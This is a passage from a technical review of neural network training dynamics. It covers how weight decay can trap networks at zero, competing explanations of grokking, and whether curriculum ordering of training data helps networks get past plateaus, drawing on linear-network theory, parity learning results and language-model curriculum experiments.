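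The exact shape of the decay matters little. A schedule that ends like (1 − p)^a, where p is the fraction of the run completed, improves with run length at the best possible rate if a is greater than q − 1 and the peak learning rate is well tuned. Cosine decay (a = 2) meets the condition on a for q below 3, and linear decay (a = 1) meets it for q below 2. A fixed non-increasing curve in absolute steps, such as η₀/t^β, can't match this rate, even if η₀ is retuned for every run length. The exponents of d'Ascoli and colleagues are therefore the best only among curves that can't reach the best rate on this problem.

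In two tests on neural networks, harder tasks also favoured later decay. A ResNet-18 trained to sort images into 100 classes did best when the learning rate decayed over the last 40% of the steps after warmup. When it only had to separate animals from other things in the same images, it did best with decay over all of those steps. Each setting had three runs of only five epochs. The theory that predicted this pattern assumes a single basin, so late decay can help on hard tasks even without barriers.

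## Does weight decay free training from bad solutions or trap it in them?

Weight decay does both. It removes flat saddle points and the most sharply curved solutions. But in a network with two or more hidden layers, it also turns the point where all weights are zero into a local minimum, and a run that comes too close to that point stays there. In grokking, a network suddenly does well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The evidence so far fits a slow drift driven by weight decay better than an escape from such a trap.

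### How the penalty makes a trap

Take the three-weight chain with target s and add a penalty of strength β on the squared weights:

½(abc − s)² + (β/2)(a² + b² + c²).

For any product u = abc, the penalty is smallest when the three weights have the same size, u^(1/3). The lowest loss for each product is therefore

½(u − s)² + (3β/2)·u^(2/3).

With s = 0.8 and β = 0.2, zero becomes a spurious local minimum. The loss is 0.320 there, rises to 0.326 at a pass near u = 0.017, and falls to 0.233 at a minimum near u = 0.56.

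The trap exists because, when the weights are small, growing them raises the penalty more than it reduces the error. If all three weights have a small size w, the error term falls by about s·w³, while the penalty rises by 3βw²/2. At w = 0.1, the error falls by 0.0008 and the penalty rises by 0.003. Growing the weights further lowers the total loss only when w exceeds about β/s, or 0.25 in this example.

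A chain of two weights has no such trap. Near zero, the gain is s·w² and the weight decay penalty is βw², so the larger coefficient determines whether the loss falls or rises as the weights grow. The Hessian eigenvalues at zero are β + s and β − s. If β is below s, zero is a strict saddle and the only minima have a product of s − β. If β is above s, zero is the global minimum.

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves that, in linear networks of any width with one output and weight decay, the point where all weights are zero is either a saddle or the global minimum if there is one hidden layer, but is a local minimum for any data if there are two or more. By contrast, the spurious minima that Yun and colleagues found in ReLU networks require data that no linear function fits.

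A weak penalty makes a small, shallow trap. For small β, its radius in w is about β/s and its energy barrier is about β³/(2s²), so dividing β by 10 lowers the barrier by a factor of 1,000. A weak signal makes the trap wider, and Ziyin and colleagues point out that ordinary random starting weights can then lie inside it. They suggest price forecasting as a task with a very weak signal. In their test, ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units stayed at zero when the signal was weak, while linear regression on the same data did not.

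### The critical penalty and hysteresis

The table shows what happens to the three-weight chain with s = 0.8 as the penalty grows. The loss at zero is always 0.320.

| Penalty β | Product at the pass | Climb out of zero | Product at the learned minimum | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.69 | 0.123 |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.0064 | 0.56 | 0.233 |
| 0.3 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.39 | 0.324 |
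| 0.351 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.2 | 0.360 |

At the critical penalty, 3(s/4)^(4/3) ≈ 0.351, the pass and the learned minimum merge, and above it only the minimum at zero remains. The learned minimum stops being the best solution at a smaller penalty, (s/2)^(4/3) ≈ 0.295. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) derives this second threshold for any depth.

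The network's state therefore depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis. Suppose the penalty rises slowly from zero while gradient flow keeps the network at a minimum. The product shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 and then collapses to zero at β = 0.351. If the penalty then falls, the network stays at zero, because zero remains a local minimum for every positive β. With two weights, the product would shrink smoothly to zero and grow back along the same curve.

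A linear network with several outputs has one such threshold for each of its singular modes, or features. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, use features of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. With one hidden layer, the network loses each feature smoothly when the penalty reaches that feature's strength. With two hidden layers, it loses them abruptly, weakest first, at penalties that the formula above gives as about 0.095, 0.21 and 0.44. The analysis is exact only when the directions in which the inputs vary line up with the features.

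Evidence from nonlinear networks is more limited. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) found five abrupt transitions in a digit classifier as the penalty changed, and at each one the network gained or lost the ability to recognise particular digits. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that earlier results on linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones only near the transition. Ziyin and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduced a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to the accuracy of a model that has learned nothing, which never happened to a linear model.

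### What weight decay removes

The two-weight network's solutions lie on the curve ab = 1. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent can settle at the second point only with a learning rate below about 0.02. A small weight decay penalty leaves only two minima, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Without weight decay, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared weights of neighbouring layers. Ladewig and colleagues show that weight decay makes this difference shrink exponentially, so a lopsided solution drifts towards a balanced one. Kamber and Parhi prove that in a chain of any length, all the global minima have the same curvature, except at the exact threshold where zero and the learned solution have the same penalized loss.

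Weight decay also removes degenerate saddles. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every critical point of the penalised loss for products of three or more weight matrices. Degenerate saddles exist only if the penalty equals the critical value of one of the features, 0.351 in the example. At any other penalty, every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle, so gradient descent with small steps from a random start almost always ends at a local minimum.

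But that minimum can be spurious. With three features of different strengths and a penalty below all the thresholds, the network has local minima where it has learned none of the features, the strongest one, the strongest two or all three, and only the last is global. Learning only the weakest feature gives a strict saddle, because the network can lower the loss by turning its weights towards a stronger one.

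So weight decay can permanently trap a network that would otherwise escape slowly. Suppose all the weights in the three-weight chain start at 0.01 and s = 0.8. Without a penalty, the chain leaves the saddle after about 125 units of time. With any penalty above 0.008, the weights shrink instead and the chain never learns. Furman and colleagues' favourable result for tree tensor networks does not rule out such traps.

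### Why wide networks need much more width

Weight decay makes the best solutions harder to find in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) divides the parameter space into regions within which each hidden unit is active on a fixed set of training examples. With n examples in d dimensions and no weight decay, about n/d units are enough to make regions with spurious minima rare. With weight decay, the network needs about min(n^d, 2^n) units for nearly all regions to contain a global minimum and no spurious one. For 100 examples in 10 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is 10 units without weight decay and 10²⁰ with it.

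The reason is that a wide network can fit the data in many ways, but very few of them have the smallest possible weights. If the inputs are at right angles to each other, a network that is too narrow will almost certainly miss these solutions. With 100 such inputs, half with positive and half with negative targets, and a million hidden units, the chance that gradient flow finds a global minimum is below one in a billion by the theorem. This holds for any scale of random starting weights, provided the penalty is not too strong.

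Even an extremely wide network can miss the global minimum when its starting weights are small. Boursier and colleagues constructed datasets on which gradient flow from small weights, with a suitably weak penalty, ends at a function that a single ReLU unit can compute, although a solution with two kinds of unit has a lower penalised loss. These failures are milder than collapse to zero, because the network fits the data almost perfectly and its weights are only somewhat larger than necessary. The solution is also simpler than the global minimum, which may help on new data.

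### When zero is the best solution

Weight decay can also be so strong that no solution is better than setting all the weights to zero. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose output is divided by a factor α, which grows as a power of the width. A unit with input weight u and output weight w can improve the fit by at most a constant times |uw|/α, but its penalty is at least β|uw|, where β is the penalty strength. If β shrinks more slowly than 1/α as the network widens, then in wide enough networks every unit with nonzero weights adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, so zero is the only global minimum.

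In their experiments on a small yacht dataset, with 1,024 hidden units and α = 1,024, SGD collapsed to zero when β was above 1/α, but AdamW did not. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the loss gradient, so it does not minimise the penalised loss. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary Adam with the penalty included in the loss also avoided zero. Adam may avoid zero because its steps do not shrink along with the gradient. Results about traps at zero that assume gradient flow or SGD may not apply to models trained with Adam or AdamW.

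### Jumps to lower rank

In matrix completion, a run can get stuck in a solution with too many features, whereas the traps described so far had too few. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix so that it has the lowest possible rank (the number of independent patterns in the matrix). Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, used the matrix with first row (1, ?) and second row (0.25, 1). Filling the gap with 4 gives rank one. Gradient descent usually fills the gap with a small number instead, which gives rank two, and stays there.

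SGD can leave such a minimum. If many minibatches in a row happen to contain entries from the same column, only weight decay acts on the weights for the other column, and they shrink towards zero, which lowers the network's rank. Wang and Jacot prove that for a small enough penalty and learning rate, SGD eventually makes these jumps from any starting point and never jumps back.

The three-weight chain shows why training cannot return once the weights have collapsed toward zero. Each minibatch gives its own estimate of the signal and pushes a weight of size w with a force of about that estimate times w². The penalty pulls the weight back with a force of βw. At w = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the weights grow only if a minibatch's estimate is above 20, when the true signal is 0.8. Smaller weights need an even larger estimate. Minibatch noise fades near zero, whereas the thermal noise in Kramers' formula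 does not, so it keeps every basin reachable from every other.

The jumps can take a very long time. In an experiment with a penalty of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the network jumped to rank one at around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot copied the network at different times and finished training the copies with a much smaller penalty and learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump found the missing entry. On a harder matrix, none of five three-layer networks jumped in 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. The theorem also assumes that SGD draws each entry independently, whereas most training runs shuffle the data and use every example once per epoch.

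Alternating between high and low values of both settings also worked, and all the jumps happened during the high periods. But if SGD runs at high values for too long, the rank will fall below the true rank.

### Trapping a network on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) measured how long a network takes to leave a state with too few features in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their linear network had two hidden layers and 170 parameters, and their data had two features, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. As the penalty changed, the features switched at about 0.42 and 0.36, close to the formula's predictions of 0.41 and 0.35.

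To trap the network, the researchers first trained it with a penalty just above the weaker feature's critical value, so that it lost that feature. They then lowered the penalty and continued training.

| Starting state | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| random weights | about 10 epochs |
| one feature learned | about 5,500 epochs |
| no feature learned | more than 10,000 epochs, in two stages |

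They also varied the learning rate η from 0.0005 to 0.005 with the batch size B fixed at 64. The logarithm of the escape time was linear in B/η (R² = 0.991), as Kramers' formula predicts for escape over a barrier. The fit has only five points, and because the batch size was fixed, it tests only the dependence on the learning rate.

The preprint's numbers are also inconsistent. The penalty for the trapping experiments is 0.32 in the text but 0.03 in the caption of the main figure. The text puts the pass at a product of 0.41 and the barrier at 0.003, but neither penalty gives that barrier under the preprint's equation. A penalty of 0.32 puts the pass at 0.093 and the barrier at 0.028, while a penalty of 0.03 gives a barrier of about 0.00002. At 0.32, the loss is also lower without the weaker feature (0.320) than with both features (0.340), so the state with both features is not the global minimum,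 contrary to the text.

The slope of the fit implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the stated value. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the shape of the landscape in 170 dimensions. But in Kramers' formula, the width of the saddle changes the factor in front of the exponential, not the slope. An error in their estimate of the noise strength could explain the gap.

The escapes are also hard to reconcile with Wang and Jacot's theorem that SGD never returns to a higher rank. The theorem covers matrix completion with small penalties and learning rates, so the experiment may fall outside it. Repeating the experiment with full batches and recording the size of the missing feature's weights during the wait would show whether minibatch noise causes the escapes.

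### Is grokking an escape from a trap?

Grokking first attracted attention in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. In these models, the training error falls early, and accuracy on new examples jumps much later. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that the network is trapped during the delay.

Their main experiments don't reproduce the delay between training and test performance, because both errors stay high until the escape. They came closer with only 25 training examples and a penalty of 0.0025. The training error levelled off below the test error, and after about 1,500 epochs the test error fell sharply. But the listed batch size is 64, so unless they drew examples with replacement, every step used all the data and there was no minibatch noise to cause an escape.

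A delay of this length doesn't require noise. In the three-weight chain with s = 0.8, the same penalty and their learning rate of 0.1, weights that start at 0.01 are outside the trap and take about 1,500 steps to grow. This calculation shows that slow growth from near zero can look much like escape from a trap, though it doesn't establish what happened in their network.

A rival explanation is that the biases of training change over time. With large starting weights, a network first fits the data almost without changing its features. Weight decay then slowly moves it towards solutions with smaller weights, which may generalise better. In a simulation by Boursier and colleagues, a ReLU network fitted its data after about 1,000 epochs, but the effective rank of its weights fell only after about 10 million. They used gradient descent without minibatches, so minibatch noise cannot have caused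 the late change. They did not measure accuracy on new data, however. Rank also falls in Wang and Jacot's jumps, but it rises in the escapes in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes grokking on modular arithmetic as a wait near a saddle. Within about 40 steps, the network's undeveloped state becomes unstable, and the network then spends thousands of steps near the resulting saddle until weight decay drives it away. In one configuration this took 8,900 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 864. If the network were escaping over a barrier, the standard deviation should be about as large as the mean. The smaller spread is evidence against a barrier, but it is weak because there were only three runs.

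These explanations make different predictions.

| | Escape over a barrier | Slow drift or departure from a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch training | no escape | the jump still comes |
| Larger batches, same learning rate | exponentially longer wait | little change |
| Stronger weight decay | higher barrier, longer wait | shorter wait if weight decay drives the change |
| Spread between runs | about as large as the mean wait | small |

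Ersoy and Wiesner summarise two other proposals, both from statistical physics. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel described grokking as an abrupt transition delayed by an entropy barrier, meaning that few of the possible states lead from one side to the other, even if crossing takes no energy. A later paper, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found no such barrier and proposed that the network relaxes slowly, as a glass does. The glass proposal has some indirect support, since Kerr Winter and Janssen saw glass-like ageing in small networks with weight decay, but their tests did not involve grokking.

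Escape from a trap may still cause sudden late learning in deep networks with a strong penalty, especially when the training loss is stuck too. It is a poor explanation for the usual form of grokking, in which the training loss is already low during the delay before the network generalizes. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

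## Does the order of the training data help a network past an obstacle?

Sometimes it does. The right examples can end a plateau that would otherwise last a very long time, and this has been proved for parity. On ordinary images and text, training on easy examples first mostly speeds up early learning and seldom improves the final model, and some orders do lasting harm. There is only indirect evidence that a helpful order takes a run to a different basin.

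### Starting on a smoother loss

Each subset of the training data has its own loss landscape. A run that starts on one subset moves downhill on that subset's loss, which may lack an obstacle that the full loss has.

Training on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones is called a curriculum. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed that this might help because it acts as a continuation method, a way of minimising functions that have many local minima. A continuation method uses a family of losses C_λ, where C₀ is smooth and easy to minimise and C₁ is the true loss. It minimises C₀, then raises λ in small steps and follows the minimum as it moves. In a curriculum, λ controls how much weight each example gets. Easy examples dominate at first, no example's weight falls as λ rises, and at λ = 1 all examples count fully.

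The two-basin function from the first section shows how smoothing a loss and then gradually removing the smoothing can avoid a trap. Averaging the function over random shifts in x with variance v changes its slope in x from x³ − x + 0.1 to x³ − (1 − 3v)x + 0.1. At v = ⅓ only one minimum is left, at x ≈ −0.46. As v shrinks to zero, this minimum moves to the good minimum at x ≈ −1.05. A run that follows it ends there even when it starts from (0.2, 1), a starting point from which plain gradient descent ends at the poor minimum. But smoothing can also erase a minimum that is deep and narrow, and the loss on easy examples need not be a smoothed version of the full loss.

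Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a network with three hidden layers that sorted pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Over 20 random starts, the test error was lowest when the network spent the first 128 of at most 256 epochs on the easy set. Networks trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the gain didn't come just from seeing more pictures. Networks that started on the easy set and networks that didn't were both trained until they stopped improving on the harder pictures, so Bengio and colleagues suggested that they had reached different local minima.

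That is a weak inference, because the same paper also reports gains that cannot come from avoiding poor local minima. A linear classifier with a convex loss, which has no such minima, had a test error of 16.3% when trained only on clean examples and 17.1% when trained on all of them.

### Targets that build up in steps

SGD may not need the training data in a helpful order if the task itself has easy parts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a number they call the leap. Suppose each of d inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is a sum of products of a few of them. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible.

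They conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at every step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d if that is larger, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table gives these estimates for 100 inputs.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10 billion |

All three targets contain the same six-way product, and the extra terms make it easier to learn, for the same reason that chains of small weights are slow to train. At the start, each weight into a hidden unit is about 1/√d, and the slope that a product of k inputs gives to one of its weights contains the other k − 1 weights as factors. For d = 100, the slope is about 1 for a single input and 0.01 for a product of three. SGD needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 steps to distinguish the smaller slope from the noise of single examples.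 In the first target, the weight for z₁ grows quickly, which leaves z₁z₂ with only one small factor, and the later products are learned one input at a time in the same way.

In an experiment with 100 inputs, the target was z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄, so the three products add 4, 4 and 5 new inputs in turn. The loss fell in four drops. The first came after roughly 100 steps, the next two after waits of roughly a million steps each, and the last after roughly 100 million. This is the saddle-to-saddle pattern again, and the size of each leap sets the length of the plateau before it.

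For normally distributed inputs, the leap counts powers as well as inputs. The target x² − 1, for which Rawal and DeWeese's escape law makes no prediction, has a leap of 2, so the conjecture gives about d steps. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on a class of targets with normally distributed inputs. The general statement is unproven and has exceptions for rare, finely balanced targets.

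### Biased examples for parity

Unlike a staircase function, parity has no simpler part to learn first. If bits are written as 1 and −1, the parity of four of them is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. Multiplying this by x₁ gives x₂x₃x₄, which averages to zero when the bits are balanced. The same holds for the other three bits, so no single bit helps predict the parity.

Now suppose that each bit has an average of μ. Because x₁² = 1, the average of x₁ times the parity is μ³, while the product of their separate averages is μ⁵. For the parity of k bits, the covariance between the parity and each bit in it is

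μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1).

For k = 4 and μ = 0.5, this covariance is 0.125 − 0.031 ≈ 0.094. Bits outside the parity still have a covariance of zero, so a nonzero covariance identifies the bits in the parity. Another way to see this is to write each bit as 0.5 + uᵢ, where uᵢ averages zero. Multiplying out the parity then gives terms with one, two, three and four of the uᵢ, which form a staircase.

The order matters when biased examples are rare. If 1% of the examples have μ = 0.5 and the rest are balanced, the covariance in the whole dataset is about 0.00125. Detecting a correlation of size c takes roughly 1/c² examples, so finding the relevant bits takes about 640,000 examples from the whole dataset but only a hundred or so from the biased ones.

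Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that ordering the data can help a network learn parities. Their curriculum trains the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network on the biased examples only, which makes the weights for the relevant bits grow while the others stay near zero. It then trains the second layer on all the data, which is a convex problem. If the share of biased examples is below about 1/d⁴, where d is the number of input bits, and the parity has a fixed number of bits, at least six, this takes on the order of d steps. Without the curriculum, any fully connected network of similar size needs at least on the order of d² steps. For 100 input bits and ignoring constants, that is 100 steps against 10,000.

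The theorem's setting is extreme. With 100 bits, fewer than one example in 100 million could be biased, and the lower bound requires batches of about 10¹⁶ examples. The bound also assumes that training adds noise to the gradients, since no one knows how to prove such a bound for ordinary SGD.

The experiments are closer to practice, using a network with four hidden layers, ordinary SGD with batches of 64, and a parity of 5 bits out of 100. The biased examples had μ = 0.98, so only about one bit in 100 was −1. The number of steps rose as the share of biased examples fell when training without the curriculum, but did not depend on that share with it. When half the examples were biased, the curriculum did harm. It also helped only with the simplest part of a target. For a sum of a 5-bit product and a separate 6-bit product, it sped up learning of only the 5-bit part, and it hardly helped when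 the target already contained a 2-bit product.

This is the clearest case in which the order of the data gets a network past an obstacle. The obstacle is a flat region, which the biased examples temporarily replace with a sloping one, so the network can get past it without climbing a barrier.

### The learning rate has to change too

The learning rate can make a curriculum look useless. In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) calculated the best order of training examples for a one-layer network that separates two classes. Half of the network's inputs determine the class and half are irrelevant. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary strongly in hard ones. The network must align its weights with the relevant inputs and keep its weights on the irrelevant ones small. Hard-to-easy training aligned the relevant weights better, while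 easy-to-hard training was better at keeping the irrelevant weights small.

At a constant learning rate and without weight decay, the best order started with easy examples, moved to hard ones and finished with easy ones. With strong weight decay, which shrinks the irrelevant weights anyway, hard-to-easy was best. But when Mignacco and Mori chose the order and the learning rate together, easy-to-hard was best in every setting they considered. The learning rate in this combination warmed up, declined gradually and dropped sharply when the hard examples began. The error was much lower than with any order at a constant rate.

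The easy-hard-easy order beat both simpler orders in a test with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with added clutter. The calculation minimises the final error and doesn't follow basins. It implies that comparing orders at one fixed learning rate can give the wrong ranking.

### Little gain on standard image tasks

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether curricula help in general. They scored each image's difficulty by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. Training started with a fraction of the images and added the rest according to one of 180 timetables, from easy to hard, from hard to easy or in random order.

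Many curriculum timetables beat the average ordinary run, but with 180 attempts some will do so by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, grouped the runs in threes as they had done for the curricula, and compared the best ordinary group with the best curriculum group. In that comparison, no order had a significant advantage on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and random order did as well as easy-to-hard.

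One likely reason is that networks already learn images in a fairly consistent order, which Wu and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. SGD similarly learns a staircase target step by step without help.

Easy-first training did help in two situations. It beat ordinary training when the budget was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and the gain grew as the budget shrank. It also did much better than ordinary training when 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. At 20% and 60% noise, the best timetables left out the mislabelled images for the whole run, so the gain came from cleaner data and not from the order.

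### Early training that does lasting harm

Order can also make the result worse. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks to convergence on half of a dataset, then continued training them on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with ones trained on all the data from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | Random start | Warm start |
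|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Three-layer tanh network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The ResNets fitted the training data equally well with or without the warm start, so it didn't trap them at a high training loss, but it led them to a solution that works less well on new images. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost little accuracy. Even a few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to make the ResNets less accurate on new images, which fits the evidence that image classifiers settle into a region of the loss landscape early in training.

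Ash and Adams also tried larger learning rates and smaller batches. Some of the warm-started networks then matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that little of the first phase of training remained. We would expect this if the networks had to leave their starting region to do well, but the low correlation doesn't show whether there was a barrier on the way.

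Their remedy is to multiply every weight by the same factor between 0 and 1 and add a little noise before each new round of training. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the predicted classes. For example, halving the weights of a three-layer network divides every output by 8, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The new data had been producing much larger gradients than the old data, and the remedy evened them out. The networks then learned faster than newly initialised ones and did about as well on unseen images.

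A related effect is the critical period, a stretch early in training when poor data do permanent damage. In 2017 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported that image classifiers trained first on blurred pictures stayed less accurate even after long training on sharp ones. The same blur did much less harm later in training.

Loss of plasticity is a more gradual version, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks after training on many in a row. Kim (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, explains it as a growing barrier around the current solution. The model concerns elastic weight consolidation, which protects old skills by penalising changes to the weights they depend on. Kim assumes that each task raises the barrier by the same amount, so by Kramers' formula the escape rate falls exponentially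 with the number of tasks. With a temperature of 0.22 and a barrier that starts at 1 and grows by 0.05 per task, the rate falls by about 20% per task and is about a tenth of its initial value after ten tasks.

The evidence for this is thin. Kim simulated a particle in a one-dimensional landscape with two wells rather than a neural network, and the growth of the barrier is an input to the simulation. The barrier grows by 0.1 per task in the simulation, twice as fast as in the formula. The networks in Ash and Adams's main experiments had no penalty that protected old skills, so this mechanism can't explain why their warm starts did worse.

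### Language models and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, data order seems to matter less as runs get longer and models get larger. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) sorted 10 billion tokens by each of six measures of difficulty and trained a half-billion-parameter model on each version. Starting with easy text sped up early progress for most of the difficulty measures, but the models finished level with or slightly ahead of one trained on randomly ordered text.

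Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three language measures, such as word frequency. They then fitted a statistical model to 14 properties of the weights to divide each run into phases. The runs all went through the same sequence of phases and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. Random order gave noisier gradients in models with up to 70 million parameters, but the differences were smaller at 410 million parameters. Reversing one of the sorted orders removed much of its advantage in accuracy. However, sorting also changed which sources came first, for instance by moving computer code to the start, so the benefit may not come from ordering the text by difficulty.

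For fine-tuning, the best order depends on the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of problem. Their mixed schedule drew half of the examples at each stage from all difficulty levels.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
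| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Maths problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Their explanation involves forgetting, not obstacles in the loss landscape. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients on two levels of difficulty, a small step of size η on level j lowers the loss on level i by about η gᵢ·gⱼ. In Sudoku, steps on the hardest puzzles also lowered the loss on easier ones, so the model could stop training on the easier ones without forgetting them. In the other two tasks this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to keep seeing easy problems.

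Results on reasoning conflict in the same way. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard order over random order in either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), which uses progressively simplified reasoning traces, easy-to-hard beat random order, hard-to-easy was worst, and a schedule that adapted to the model was best. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, easy-to-hard order favours performance on hard problems and hard-to-easy order favours performance on easy ones, but neither matches an even mixture overall.

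Easy tasks could remove one obstacle in reinforcement learning. A model rewarded only for correct answers gets no signal from hard problems it never solves, much like a network trained on balanced parity. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that including trivial and easy tasks improved results on hard ones, though a fixed easy-to-hard order could make the model forget earlier tasks.

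The largest gain appears in agents trained in simulated environments. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), a designed sequence of six environments led to success in every run, while random sequences did so in 10% of runs with short training and 63% with long training. But sorting the random sequences by complexity raised the short-training success rate to only 13%, so most of the gain seems to come from the choice of environments.

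### Has anyone seen a curriculum change the basin?

These language-model and reinforcement-learning experiments measured accuracies, gradients, training phases and success rates, but not barriers. The experiments that do test for separate basins, such as the branching experiments by Frankle and colleagues and by Di Carlo and colleagues, compare one random order with another, so they can't show that easy examples lead to a better region. The learning rate also affects the results of such tests. In *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024), different orders of CIFAR-10 led to separate regions, but at a learning rate of 0.0003 they led to the same one.

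A direct test would train two copies of a network from the same weights, one with the curriculum and one with shuffled data, and finish both on the full dataset at the same learning rate. The experimenter could then measure the linear barrier between them in the full training loss and compare it with the barrier between pairs of shuffled runs, to see whether the curriculum separated the networks more than reshuffling does. Bengio and colleagues' shapes task would be a good starting point because the network is small and the curriculum clearly helped.
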